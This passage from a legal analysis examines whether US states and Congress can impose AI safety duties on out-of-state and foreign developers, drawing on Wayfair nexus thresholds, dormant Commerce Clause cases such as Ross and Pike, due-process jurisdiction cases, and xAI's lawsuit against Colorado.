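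A legislature can also write a training rule as a condition of entering its market. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* describes a non-binding European Parliament report that takes this approach to copyright. Models would have to respect EU rules wherever the developer trained them, or stay off the EU market. This approach lets the legislature regulate a local act, the sale of the model, but the developer must still choose between retraining and leaving. Few developers would give up California, though they might well leave Vermont. Josephson cites California's cancer warnings, which appear on products in other states because manufacturers find it cheaper to label everything than to predict which items will end up in California. He welcomes the protection this gives people elsewhere. Frazier objects that people in other states have no control over the legislators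 who made the rule, and that a state's economic weight should not give it power over them.

Some indivisible duties, however, cost little to meet. When a developer publishes a safety report, people everywhere can read it, and the chatbot they use doesn't change. If ten states accept the same report, the tenth adds almost nothing to the cost, whereas a tenth sales tax means another set of rates and returns. The saving disappears if each state requires its own format and tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats harmonization across jurisdictions as critical to reducing developers' compliance burdens. An agreement among states to accept one another's reports could make it easier to comply with AI laws, as the Streamlined Agreement did with South Dakota's sales tax. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have built their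 frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can generally meet such duties without training a separate model for each state.

### Harm does not follow local sales

At a tax rate of 5 percent, South Dakota loses at most $5,000 a year by exempting a seller with no more than $100,000 of sales. The legislature can therefore work out in advance the most that each exempt seller will cost the state. It can't work out a similar limit on the harm from an exempt AI developer's model. A model with 3,000 local users might help one of them design a dangerous pathogen, while a model with 3 million might cause no serious harm. Someone abroad could also use a model that has no users in Vermont to attack a Vermont hospital's computers.

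A model's abilities can also change after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent when someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory. User numbers and revenue could stay the same while the possible damage grew.

For many harms, though, the number of users is a reasonable guide. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000, ten times as many conversations will mislead about ten times as many people. The number of users also affects the risk of deliberate misuse. If one person in 10 million would try to build a weapon, there is about a 2 percent chance that a model with 200,000 users has such a user, and a model with 50 million users probably has several. But that risk depends on users worldwide, whereas a nexus threshold counts only local ones.

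The better reply is that a nexus threshold is supposed to show a developer's link to the place, not to measure harm. A legislature can use local subscriptions to show that link and a separate test to pick out the dangerous models. This would still leave out a dangerous model with few local users. Berman argues that the effects of a company's activities can be a plausible basis for a court's jurisdiction even without a territorial link, and a legislature could try to cover such a model on similar grounds. *Wayfair* would give it little help, because the Court relied on business that sellers had already done, while the legislature would be relying on harm that the model threatens to cause.

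### Collecting a tax and changing one's own conduct

The retailers in *Wayfair* conceded that South Dakota could tax their customers' purchases, but developers have made no equivalent concession about AI. Among other points, xAI disputes whether Colorado may regulate development work done in California.

The burden is also different. A retailer collects the tax from its customer and bears the cost of the paperwork. A developer has to run and pay for safety tests, and perhaps delay a product because of the results. It may also have to publish information its competitors would like.

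But collecting a tax is also conduct. The retailer has to register, classify its products, keep records and deal with audits. Before the Court let states require collection, Colorado had imposed notice and reporting requirements on out-of-state retailers. Kennedy described these requirements as falling just short of collecting the tax, and he cited a list of nine states with similar statutes. A duty to report AI incidents is more like Colorado's requirements than like the tax itself, because both make a company tell others what it knows about its own dealings.

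Rules from outside tax law give the drafter a stronger reply. Courts have repeatedly upheld state laws that made online companies change how they did business. Besides the captioning and price-gouging cases, Goldsmith and Volokh cite a California decision about a company that could have told California customers at checkout that the state had not certified its water-treatment devices. They also cite a New Jersey law that required online gambling companies to install software to check where their customers were. These decisions support a duty to act, but they depended largely on the company's ability to tell which customers or transactions the state's law covered. They help a legislature that wants to require warnings or age checks much more than one that wants to control training.

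### Open-weight models may have no sales to count

South Dakota's rule works because a seller has records of what it sold and where it sent it. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has similar records. The developer of an open-weight model may not, because it publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. People can then share the files, run the model on their own computers and build products with it without paying the developer or sending it any data. Download counts don't help much, because a single download might be used for a student's experiment or for a service with a million customers.

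Large American businesses already use such models, including Chinese ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Suppose an American travel company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers to answer customers' questions. Millions of Americans might use the model even though its developer has only posted the files on a public website, and has no American revenue, no American accounts and no way to count those users. This undermines the central inference in *Wayfair*, that a seller who does a large amount of business in a state has chosen to trade there.

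Ansari distinguishes between the developer, who trains a model, the deployer, who runs it for others, and the user. In a chatbot subscription, one company is often both developer and deployer. With an open-weight model, the developer and deployer may never have dealt with each other, and someone else may have retrained the model in between and removed its built-in safeguards.

The best reply is that a state can regulate the local company that deploys the model. An essay on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that a state can punish deployers in its own territory without help from other countries. According to the essay, there will probably be many deployers, so they won't be a small group with a shared interest in lenient enforcement. Those that obey the law will want the state to enforce it against competitors that don't. Even a deployer with no local office, such as a California company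 with customers in Vermont, will usually have sales that can count toward a nexus threshold.

In tax terms, this means pursuing the buyer when the state cannot reach the seller. That mostly failed with the use tax, but businesses that deploy AI are fewer and easier to find than individual shoppers, and they have assets a state can seize. It will not work against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

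A deployer also cannot do everything that a developer can. It can test the finished model, monitor its answers and warn users, but it cannot change the original training data or find out what the developer left out of its documentation. Yew and colleagues note that the EU AI Act gives separate duties to different companies in the supply chain because those further upstream may be better placed to prevent harm. A legislature could put some pressure on the developer by forbidding local companies to deploy a model unless its developer has published certain test results. A developer that also sells access to its model would have a reason to comply, though one that earns nothing from its users would have much less.

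### How well the analogy fits each kind of duty

Safety frameworks and testing rules are the hardest duties to classify as local or wider in effect. A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing one doesn't change the product for anyone. If the law also makes the developer follow the framework, it may affect users everywhere, though in ways the developer largely chose. The effects of a testing rule can stay fairly local if it only delays the launch in the state that requires the tests, since the developer can release the model elsewhere in the meantime. The rule affects users everywhere if the developer has to retrain the model because of the results.

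These ratings apply to a developer that can count its local users. If the developer of an open-weight model has no such count, a state has to rely mainly on what a local deployer can do.

| Kind of duty | Can the developer confine it to one place? | Could a local deployer carry it out? | Fit with the sales tax analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to local users | Yes, by showing it only to them | Yes | Close |
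| Incident report | Yes, if it covers only incidents that affect residents | Yes, for incidents in its own service | Fairly close |
| Published safety framework | No, but one document can serve many places | Only for its own use of the model | Moderate, and better if states accept the same document |
| Testing before release | Partly: the launch can wait in one place, but repairs may change the model everywhere | Partly: it can test the finished model | Weak to moderate |
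| Limits on training | Rarely, and usually at great cost | No, except for training it does itself | Poor |

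## Checking a US state's power under the Commerce Clause

A state that proves nexus has met one of the four conditions that *Complete Auto* set for taxes. Those conditions fit an AI safety law poorly, since it raises no money to apportion among states. When a state regulates interstate business instead of taxing it, courts ask whether the law discriminates against outsiders, burdens interstate commerce too heavily, or controls conduct in other states. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, the American Innovators Network, discusses how these limits apply to AI laws. After the Supreme Court sent *Wayfair* back, the retailers settled with South Dakota in October 2018, so no court finished applying the limits to the state's sales tax law.

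Suppose Vermont requires developers with at least 50,000 users in the state to publish a safety framework, test new models before offering them to Vermonters, and never train a model on a certain kind of personal data. The number of users may establish that Vermont can regulate these companies, but not which of their activities it can regulate or how much cost it can impose on people elsewhere.

### Laws that favor local companies

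Vermont's law treats a developer in Burlington and one in San Francisco alike, so it doesn't discriminate on its face, but in practice it may bind only out-of-state developers. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado, lists four major developers that sell to businesses (xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), all with headquarters in California. Binding only out-of-state developers is probably not enough to make the law discriminatory. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations, even though Maryland had no oil producers and the ban fell entirely on out-of-state companies.

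A size threshold needs more care because it can favor local companies. Massachusetts once gave better sales rights to wineries that produced no more than 30,000 gallons a year. Every winery in the state was under that limit, and in 2010 a federal appeals court struck the law down because it favored local wineries in both purpose and effect. If Vermont exempts developers with revenue under $50 million, and its largest local developer earns $45 million, the legislature should be able to justify the figure by the cost of compliance. A nexus threshold carries less risk, since it also covers a local company with 50,000 Vermont users. South Dakota's threshold favored out-of-state sellers, because local shops had to collect the tax from their first sale.

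### Weighing burdens against benefits

The balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). A company grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them across the border in California. The state ordered it to pack them in Arizona, so that the boxes would show where the good fruit came from. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court accepted that Arizona could try to protect its growers' reputation, but found that interest too slight to justify the expense.

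Lawyers call this Pike balancing, and it is the source of the "clearly excessive" standard for even-handed laws. The federal appeals court that covers Colorado also considers whether the state could achieve as much with less effect on interstate commerce. Arnold & Porter note that courts rarely strike down laws under Pike balancing, but often let challengers demand documents and testimony first, so even a winning state may spend years in litigation.

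Vermont's duty to publish a safety framework should pass, because one document can serve every state. The testing rule is harder to judge. If it only delays the launch in Vermont, the burden falls mostly on Vermonters who have to wait. A long list of tests unique to Vermont would look worse, particularly if other states already require good ones. The training rule imposes by far the largest burden.

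The legislature can strengthen its case most by showing the law's benefits. xAI objected that Colorado's law contained no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination, and that existing federal and state laws already banned the discrimination the law was meant to prevent. South Dakota had written its reasons for collecting the tax into its Act. Vermont can likewise record incidents that affected residents, explain which existing laws fail to cover them, and say why each duty would help.

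### The pork case

In 2018 Californians voted for Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. Two farm groups sued. They said farmers across the country would have to rebuild barns, raising costs by more than $13 a pig, or 9.2 percent. According to Arnold & Porter, the groups alleged a total cost of between $290 million and $348 million. The lower courts dismissed the complaint before trial, so the Supreme Court had to assume these figures were true.

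The farm groups lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). They conceded that Proposition 12 did not discriminate but argued for an almost automatic ban on state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. None of the nine justices accepted that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that in a national market many state laws influence what people do in other states, and that companies that choose to sell in several states must normally obey the laws of each. The older cases the groups relied on involved states that had tied local prices to prices charged elsewhere.

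Gorsuch left some limits on state power in place. In a footnote, he distinguished Proposition 12 from a law that directly regulates transactions outside the state by people with no connection to that state. He also acknowledged that disputes about where one state's authority ends may arise under parts of the Constitution other than the dormant Commerce Clause.

The justices divided over Pike balancing in a way that makes the next case hard to predict:

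| Justices | Could a court weigh these costs against these benefits? | Had the farmers alleged a substantial burden? | Who should win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | California |
| Barrett | No | Yes | California |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | The farmers, at this stage |

Gorsuch thought judges had no way to compare money with the humane treatment of animals. Six justices declined to abandon balancing, so it remains the law. Four justices found the burden too small, because farmers could give all their pigs more room, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there. The Arnold & Porter memo presents their reasoning as the opinion of the Court, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not join it. Five justices thought the farmers had described a substantial burden. California won because Barrett thought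 no court could weigh that burden against a moral benefit.

Barrett wrote that she would have let the farmers' claim proceed if it had been possible to weigh the law's benefits against its costs. Her vote matters for an AI law because that comparison may be easier to make. A law meant to reduce fraud, for example, protects money. A law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe is harder to weigh, because nobody can say with much confidence how likely the catastrophe is or how far a published report would reduce the risk.

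### What Ross implies for training rules

Proposition 12 is the nearest precedent for a rule about how developers train models. It controls how farmers in Iowa keep their pigs by setting a condition for selling pork in California. Vermont could likewise forbid anyone to offer Vermonters a model trained on the banned data. After *Ross*, such a rule is not invalid merely because developers in California would have to change their methods.

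Vermont's actual wording is riskier because it covers models that have no nexus with the state, as long as their developer clearly has one. It bars a developer with 50,000 local users from ever training *a model* on the banned data, even a model that it sells only in Asia or uses only in its own laboratory. Arnold & Porter warn that doing some business in a state may not allow the state to regulate a company's AI work elsewhere, if that work has little effect in the state. A drafter should therefore attach each duty to the models that the developer offers in the state, and use the nexus threshold only to decide which developers the duty covers.

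Rewording Vermont's training rule would not remove its burden on interstate commerce. The farm groups alleged a 9.2 percent rise in costs, whereas training a second frontier model for Vermont might nearly double a developer's training costs. The memo lists two kinds of law among the best remaining candidates for a Pike challenge: laws that companies cannot avoid by separating their production, and laws whose costs fall mainly on consumers in other states. Vermont's rule is open to the first objection, and also to the second because people in other states would pay most of the cost of retraining.

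A company that runs its own chatbot can block visitors from Vermont, which weakens its claim that the state has imposed rules on the whole country. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once it has published the files. If Vermont's law applied whenever someone "used" a model there, this developer could be liable because of strangers' choices. Arnold & Porter consider such a law more vulnerable, although they concede that a court might treat giving a model away as just one way of doing business, which the Commerce Clause does not protect.

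Since *Ross*, at least one appeals court has struck down a state law for controlling transactions elsewhere. Minnesota had limited the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even for sales outside the state, and the court held in 2025 that Minnesota could not control the prices of those out-of-state sales. An AI law that capped what a developer charges customers in other states would face the same objection, but safety laws rarely set prices.

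### When the developer is in another country

The Constitution also gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations, and courts review state interference with that commerce more strictly. The main case is *Japan Line, Ltd. v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), in which the Supreme Court struck down a county property tax on Japanese companies' shipping containers that spent short periods in California ports. Japan already taxed the containers at their full value. The Court added two conditions to the four in *Complete Auto*. A state tax on foreign commerce must not create a substantial risk of taxation by several countries at once, and it must not prevent the federal government from "speaking with one voice" on foreign trade.

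The Court applied these conditions much less strictly in *Barclays Bank PLC v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). California taxed multinational companies on a share of their worldwide income, based on their payroll, property and sales in the state. Barclays, a British bank, complained of double taxation and heavy paperwork. Foreign governments had protested, and Britain had passed a law allowing it to retaliate. The Court still upheld the tax. Congress knew about the method and had repeatedly declined to ban it, and the Court held that executive branch objections without the force of law could not make the tax unconstitutional.

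Both cases concern taxes, so it's less settled how the two conditions apply to a safety law. If Vermont and South Korea each require a report from a developer in Seoul, the developer has some extra work but can often reuse the same tests. That is a lighter burden than having two governments tax the full value of the same container. It would be worse if Vermont required the developer to publish something that Korean law required it to keep secret.

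*Barclays* helps Vermont on the second condition. The White House opposes many state AI laws, but Congress has not banned them, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. This record is weaker evidence of consent than Congress's long acceptance of California's tax method. An international agreement could change the result. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because it conflicted with the president's agreements with European governments. If a president agreed with other countries on how they would test AI models, a court could strike down a state law requiring different disclosures from foreign developers for the same reason.

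A state should also avoid singling out foreign companies. A Vermont law that required only Chinese or Korean developers to publish safety reports would discriminate against foreign commerce, and a court would probably strike it down unless Vermont had a very strong justification and no neutral alternative.

### The argument that state AI laws go too far

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue against many of these laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. They argue that Congress should govern the national market for models, while states punish harmful uses, such as fraud, within their borders. They object that several state bills impose costs nationwide for little local benefit, and that startups have few ways to avoid those costs. They also think mandatory assessments of catastrophic risks could make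 products less safe by taking staff away from more ordinary problems.

Their strongest example involves New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature had passed by September 2025. It covered models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A developer in Texas that never dealt with a New Yorker could be liable if another company built a New York service on its model, perhaps even if the developer had forbidden its use there. The objection is serious for open-weight models, but a nexus threshold based on the developer's own sales or accounts would answer much of it.

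The argument about startups is less persuasive. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study finding that Europe's privacy law cut profits by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. But the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market and gives small companies no special exemption. A legislature can exempt them itself with a size threshold like California's. Perault and Ramaswamy also cite an official estimate that a California bill, AB 1018, could cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Those agencies are in California, so their expenses don't show a burden on other states.

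The best published replies are still those of Goldsmith and Volokh and the *Harvard Law Review* blog, which rely on a company's ability to locate its users and change its service for them. The industry's own memo partly supports this reasoning. Perault and Ramaswamy describe the technical barriers that might keep a model out of New York as trivially easy to get around, but Arnold & Porter think a Pike claim is unlikely to succeed where a company can separate its markets by "geofencing" (blocking or changing a service according to the user's location). Imperfect geofencing may be enough if the law requires only reasonable efforts, and a drafter could write that standard into the statute.

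### xAI's case against Colorado

*xAI v. Weiser* could have tested many of these arguments. xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the state's AI Act was due to take effect. The Act required developers to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and medical care, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI claimed that the Act violated freedom of speech and equal protection, was too vague, regulated conduct outside Colorado, and failed Pike balancing.

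xAI did not dispute that it does business in Colorado, and its complaint mentions many registered users and some business customers there. Its Commerce Clause claims therefore did not rest on a lack of nexus with the state. The Act defined a consumer as any Colorado resident, even one who was outside Colorado at the time. xAI gave the example of a healthcare company with no Colorado office that used Grok to make a medical decision about a Colorado resident visiting one of its clinics in another state. xAI could be liable for that decision, although everything relevant except the patient's home address was outside Colorado.

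xAI's best Commerce Clause argument is probably that Colorado's law reaches conduct outside the state. It cited a 2022 federal appeals court decision rejecting a Minnesota law on bullion dealers that covered trades anywhere in the world with a Minnesota resident. But Colorado could have avoided the problem by covering only decisions about people in the state or services offered there. The footnote in *Ross* helps xAI less than it suggests in its complaint, because the footnote refers to people with no connection to the state and xAI has customers in Colorado. xAI based its *Pike* claim partly on the cost of changing Grok nationwide, but it hedged on whether compliance would require retraining the model.

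The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act on April 24, relying only on equal protection. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, point out that its complaint did not mention the Act's possible effects on interstate commerce, even though the president had told the department to use the Commerce Clause against state AI laws. So the government could win its part of the case without the court deciding whether the Commerce Clause limits state laws that reach out-of-state developers.

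The parties then agreed to wait, and Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), issued by a federal magistrate judge on April 27, bars Colorado from starting an investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced the Act in the same legislative session. xAI must make its request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the pause was not a ruling on the merits, since Colorado was already likely to replace the law.

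Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law relies mainly on notices. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that it has no size threshold and covers nonprofits. A company that uses an automated system to help make an important decision must tell people, explain an unfavorable result, and let them correct wrong data. Companies can generally limit these steps to one state, so xAI's argument about changing Grok for the whole country would be harder to make against the new law.

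The lawsuit continued after Colorado changed its law and was still under way in early October, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Colorado held a hearing on draft rules on October 26, so xAI's 28 days had not begun by then. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, expected final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. The court has not decided xAI's Commerce Clause claims, and may never do so if the company drops them because the new law is milder.

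### Federal attempts to displace state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law to displace state AI laws, but the executive branch has tried other means. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, created the litigation task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of such laws by March 11, 2026, but Cooper and colleagues found that the department had not done so by late April.

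In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law. The group is probably right about the policy statement, since an agency needs power from Congress to make rules that override state law, and a policy statement is not such a rule. A court could still find a conflict between a state law and the federal statute the commission enforces. The executive order can't repeal a state statute either, though it can direct federal lawyers to sue.

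Congress could settle the matter, but its drafts have differed sharply. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a proposal that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Vermont's training rule would have been at risk. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but preserve generally applicable laws and rules for companies that deploy AI. Broadband Breakfast calls it narrower than the executive actions, but it would displace the duties most likely to survive a Commerce Clause challenge.

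On November 19 Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor instead, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. That version may have a better chance in the new Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and expects differing state laws to continue.

A federal floor would not automatically protect Vermont from a Commerce Clause challenge. The Supreme Court has required Congress to be unmistakably clear when it allows states to burden interstate commerce in ways the clause would otherwise forbid. If a provision states only that the federal act does not displace stricter state laws, courts could still apply Pike balancing to those laws. If Congress wants to let states set stricter rules for out-of-state developers, it should authorize those rules expressly.

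## Checking power over a foreign company under due process and international law

Even if a state's AI law is valid, a court needs power over a foreign developer to hear the state's case against it. *Quill* held in 1992 that due process does not require a company to have people or property in the state. But the developer can still argue that it never chose to form a connection with the state, or that the lawsuit is unrelated to the connection it has.

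### From shoe salesmen to a British machine

The Supreme Court established the modern test, minimum contacts, in a dispute much like an AI regulator's. Washington State sued the International Shoe Company of St. Louis for unpaid contributions to the state's unemployment fund. The company employed about a dozen salesmen in Washington but had no office there, and the Court ruled for the state in 1945. *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applies the test in three steps: the company must have deliberately made contact with the state, the claim must arise from or relate to that contact, and the lawsuit must be reasonable. If the first two are met, the company needs a "compelling case" that the lawsuit is unreasonable. A Japanese valve maker succeeded on this third step in *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior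 Court* (1987). The Supreme Court would not let California decide whether it owed money to a Taiwanese tire maker, partly because the injured Californian had already settled and left the case. A state that is enforcing its own safety law has a much stronger interest in the outcome than California had in *Asahi*.

Robert Nicastro, a New Jersey worker, lost on the first step in the U.S. Supreme Court's *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Robert Nicastro* (2011). He had injured his hand in a metal-shearing machine made in Britain. The Court noted that the manufacturer had no office, property, staff or advertising in New Jersey. It sold through an American distributor and sent officials to American trade shows, but none in New Jersey. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Decision Limits Use of Stream of Commerce Jurisdiction Theory*, there was evidence of at most four of its machines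 in the state.

Six justices agreed that Nicastro could not sue in New Jersey, but for different reasons. Justice Kennedy, who later wrote *Wayfair*, and three colleagues thought the company had to aim its conduct at New Jersey in particular, and that wanting American customers in general was not enough. Justices Breyer and Alito, whose votes decided the case, thought existing precedents already ruled out jurisdiction based on an isolated sale, and they did not want to announce a new rule without knowing more about modern commerce.

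*Nicastro* would help a Korean developer that sold access to its model only to a California company whose chatbot then gained a few customers in New Jersey. It would be much less helpful to a developer with 50,000 New Jersey accounts of its own.

### What a count of users can prove

*State of Vermont v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Vermont Supreme Court, 2025) is especially useful to an AI regulator because it involved a state enforcing its own consumer protection law against an online service. Vermont alleged that Meta had designed Instagram to be addictive to teenagers and misled the public about its safety. At least 29,000 Vermont teenagers used Instagram every day. Meta replied that it offered the same service everywhere and that Vermonters had chosen to sign up.

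The court ruled for Vermont, relying on both the number of users and allegations that Meta made agreements with them, collected their personal data, sold Vermont businesses advertising aimed at them, and studied how to make them use Instagram more. It acknowledged that merely being able to open an app in a state may not be enough for jurisdiction.

Meta appealed, arguing in its *Application for Extension of Time* (2025) that the U.S. Supreme Court had consistently left the question of internet contacts open. In May 2026, the justices declined to hear the case. They gave no explanation, which is typical (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court rejects Meta's appeal in Vermont social media addiction case*, 2026). The Vermont decision therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

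The results of similar cases do not follow the size of the numbers:

| Case | Business in the state | Could the court hear the claim? | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keeton v. Hustler* (1984) | 10,000 to 15,000 magazines a month | Yes | The claim concerned what the magazine had printed |
| *Nicastro* (2011) | At most four machines | No | A distributor made the sales |
| *be2 v. Ivanov* (2011) | 20 free dating profiles | No | Little else linked the site to Illinois |
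| *Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2017) | Almost 187 million pills, for more than $900 million | No, for patients from other states | They had not obtained or taken the drug there |
| *UMG v. Kurbanov* (2020) | About 500,000 website visitors | Yes | The sites sold advertising space targeted by location |
| *Vermont v. Meta* (2025) | At least 29,000 teenagers a day | Yes | Meta sold local advertising and studied local users |

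A large user count helps with the first step because thousands of regular customers are hard to describe as an accident. Kurbanov lived in Russia, had never visited the United States, and charged nothing for his websites, but he still had to answer a lawsuit in Virginia. Revenue is probably better evidence than users, since a developer that bills people at Vermont addresses knows it is selling to Vermonters. A free chatbot without advertising is a harder case. The state could point to the developer's terms of service and to its use of Vermonters' conversations to train later models, which resembles the exchange of service for data in *Meta*.

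However, no count of users or revenue can satisfy the second step, as the $900 million in *Bristol-Myers Squibb* shows. If Vermont sues a developer for failing to publish a safety report on a chatbot that Vermonters use, the claim clearly relates to the developer's business in the state. If Vermont sues over a model that the developer sells only in Asia, having 50,000 Vermont users of a different model doesn't supply that connection. Even a physical presence may not be enough. In 2024 a federal appeals court dismissed a privacy claim about a restaurant chain's website because the claim was not sufficiently related to the chain's roughly 85 restaurants in the state.

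The state does not have to prove that the local business caused the harm. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), people injured in Montana and Minnesota could sue Ford in their home states over cars it had first sold elsewhere, because Ford served the market for its cars in both states. Berman suggests this decision may have loosened the second step, and would go further by treating the amount of local business and its relevance to the claim as a sliding scale. The Supreme Court rejected a similar scale in *Bristol-Myers Squibb*.

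Meeting a statute's nexus threshold therefore does not guarantee that a court can hear the case. Vermont and California, at least, need no special provision for suing AI developers, because their general statutes on defendants from outside the state already reach as far as due process allows.

### A Canadian company in a California court

In 2019, Brandon Briskin used his iPhone in California to buy athletic wear from a California retailer's website. Shopify, a Canadian company based in Ottawa, ran the checkout without showing its name. Briskin alleges that Shopify put tracking cookies on his phone, built a profile of him from the data and sold it. Shopify argued that he could sue in Canada, New York or Delaware but not in California, because it served merchants everywhere and was indifferent to where their customers lived.

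A trial judge and three appeals judges agreed that California had no jurisdiction over Shopify. An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed in April 2025, although only 8 percent of Shopify's merchants were in California as of 2018. It held that a company that chooses its contacts with a state cannot escape a lawsuit by having the same contacts with every other state. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a company could direct its business at all fifty states and avoid this kind of jurisdiction in each one. Kennedy had made a similar complaint about the physical presence test in *Wayfair*.

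The decision divided businesses and regulators. Thirty states and the District of Columbia supported Briskin, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, according to Insurance Journal (2025), warned of harm to companies that supply background software worldwide. In dissent, Judge Consuelo Callahan objected to a "traveling cookie rule" that would create jurisdiction wherever a customer went. The majority answered that Shopify allegedly knew where the phone was. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *Ninth Circuit Substantially Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over E-Commerce Businesses* (2025), considers the ruling a departure from long-established precedent.

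Goldman (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*, lists three precedents as overruled, but the Ninth Circuit rejected only certain passages in two of them and kept their results. One of those two allowed a Japanese entertainment company to sue in the United States over a Hong Kong video site, partly because the site's operator had arranged for it to load faster for users there. A developer that rents servers near its American users so that its service responds faster would be making a similar choice.

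*Briskin* does not cover every website that Californians can open, because the court kept its rule that a plaintiff must show "something more" than access. It also stressed that Shopify had secretly taken data from a phone it knew to be in California. A chatbot company that identifies its users' locations and stores their conversations is in a fairly similar position, but could try to distinguish itself if it openly explains its data practices. A company without an American subsidiary could also try to distinguish itself, because Briskin had sued two American subsidiaries along with the Canadian parent, but that argument looks weak because the court's reasoning depended on what the software did in California.

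The case has continued, and the ruling on jurisdiction still stands. Bloomberg Law's *Shopify Data Privacy Plaintiff Must Try Again After Dismissal* (2026) reports that the trial judge dismissed the complaint in January 2026 because it lacked detail about what Shopify was doing in 2019. Briskin added allegations, and on July 30 the judge refused to dismiss the amended complaint, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify loses a second bid to dismiss a California class action* (2026).

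### How much further Congress can go

Congress has more freedom than a state because *Fuld* released it from the minimum contacts test. Earlier in that case, a jury had ordered the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority to pay American victims of attacks in Israel $218.5 million, which the law tripled to $655.5 million. An appeals court threw out the award in 2016 because the attackers had not aimed at the United States. In 2019 Congress passed a statute that treats the two bodies as consenting to such lawsuits if they make certain payments to convicted attackers or dead attackers' families, or conduct certain activities in the United States.

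The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute without relying on this supposed consent. The Court found it enough that Congress had tied jurisdiction to conduct with a meaningful relationship to the United States. Roberts drew partly on a 1933 tax case, in which the Court had said that due process limits a state's power to tax across its borders more than it limits the federal government's. *Fifth Amendment — Due Process — Personal Jurisdiction — Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits the decision with bringing some clarity to a notoriously confused subject.

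A federal AI law would differ from this statute in two ways. A chatbot with two million American users has far more to do with the United States than an attack in Israel does, which strengthens the case for jurisdiction. But the terrorism statute named two organizations that the government had dealt with for decades, and Roberts contrasted them with a "run-of-the-mill private defendant". A law that covered every foreign developer with, say, 100 American users would go well beyond what the Court approved. The Court also left open whether a federal court's jurisdiction must be reasonable in the circumstances, as a state court's must.

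Congress would do best to provide for nationwide service in the AI law, so that plaintiffs and regulators can bring a developer before a federal court from anywhere in the country. Without such a provision, a federal court ordinarily has no more power over a defendant than the courts of the state where it sits, although a separate rule covers some federal claims against companies that are beyond the jurisdiction of every state's courts. In 2002 a federal appeals court considered a foreign drug company's contacts with the whole country because the securities law behind the claim provided for nationwide service. It found jurisdiction because the company had marketed its shares to American investors.

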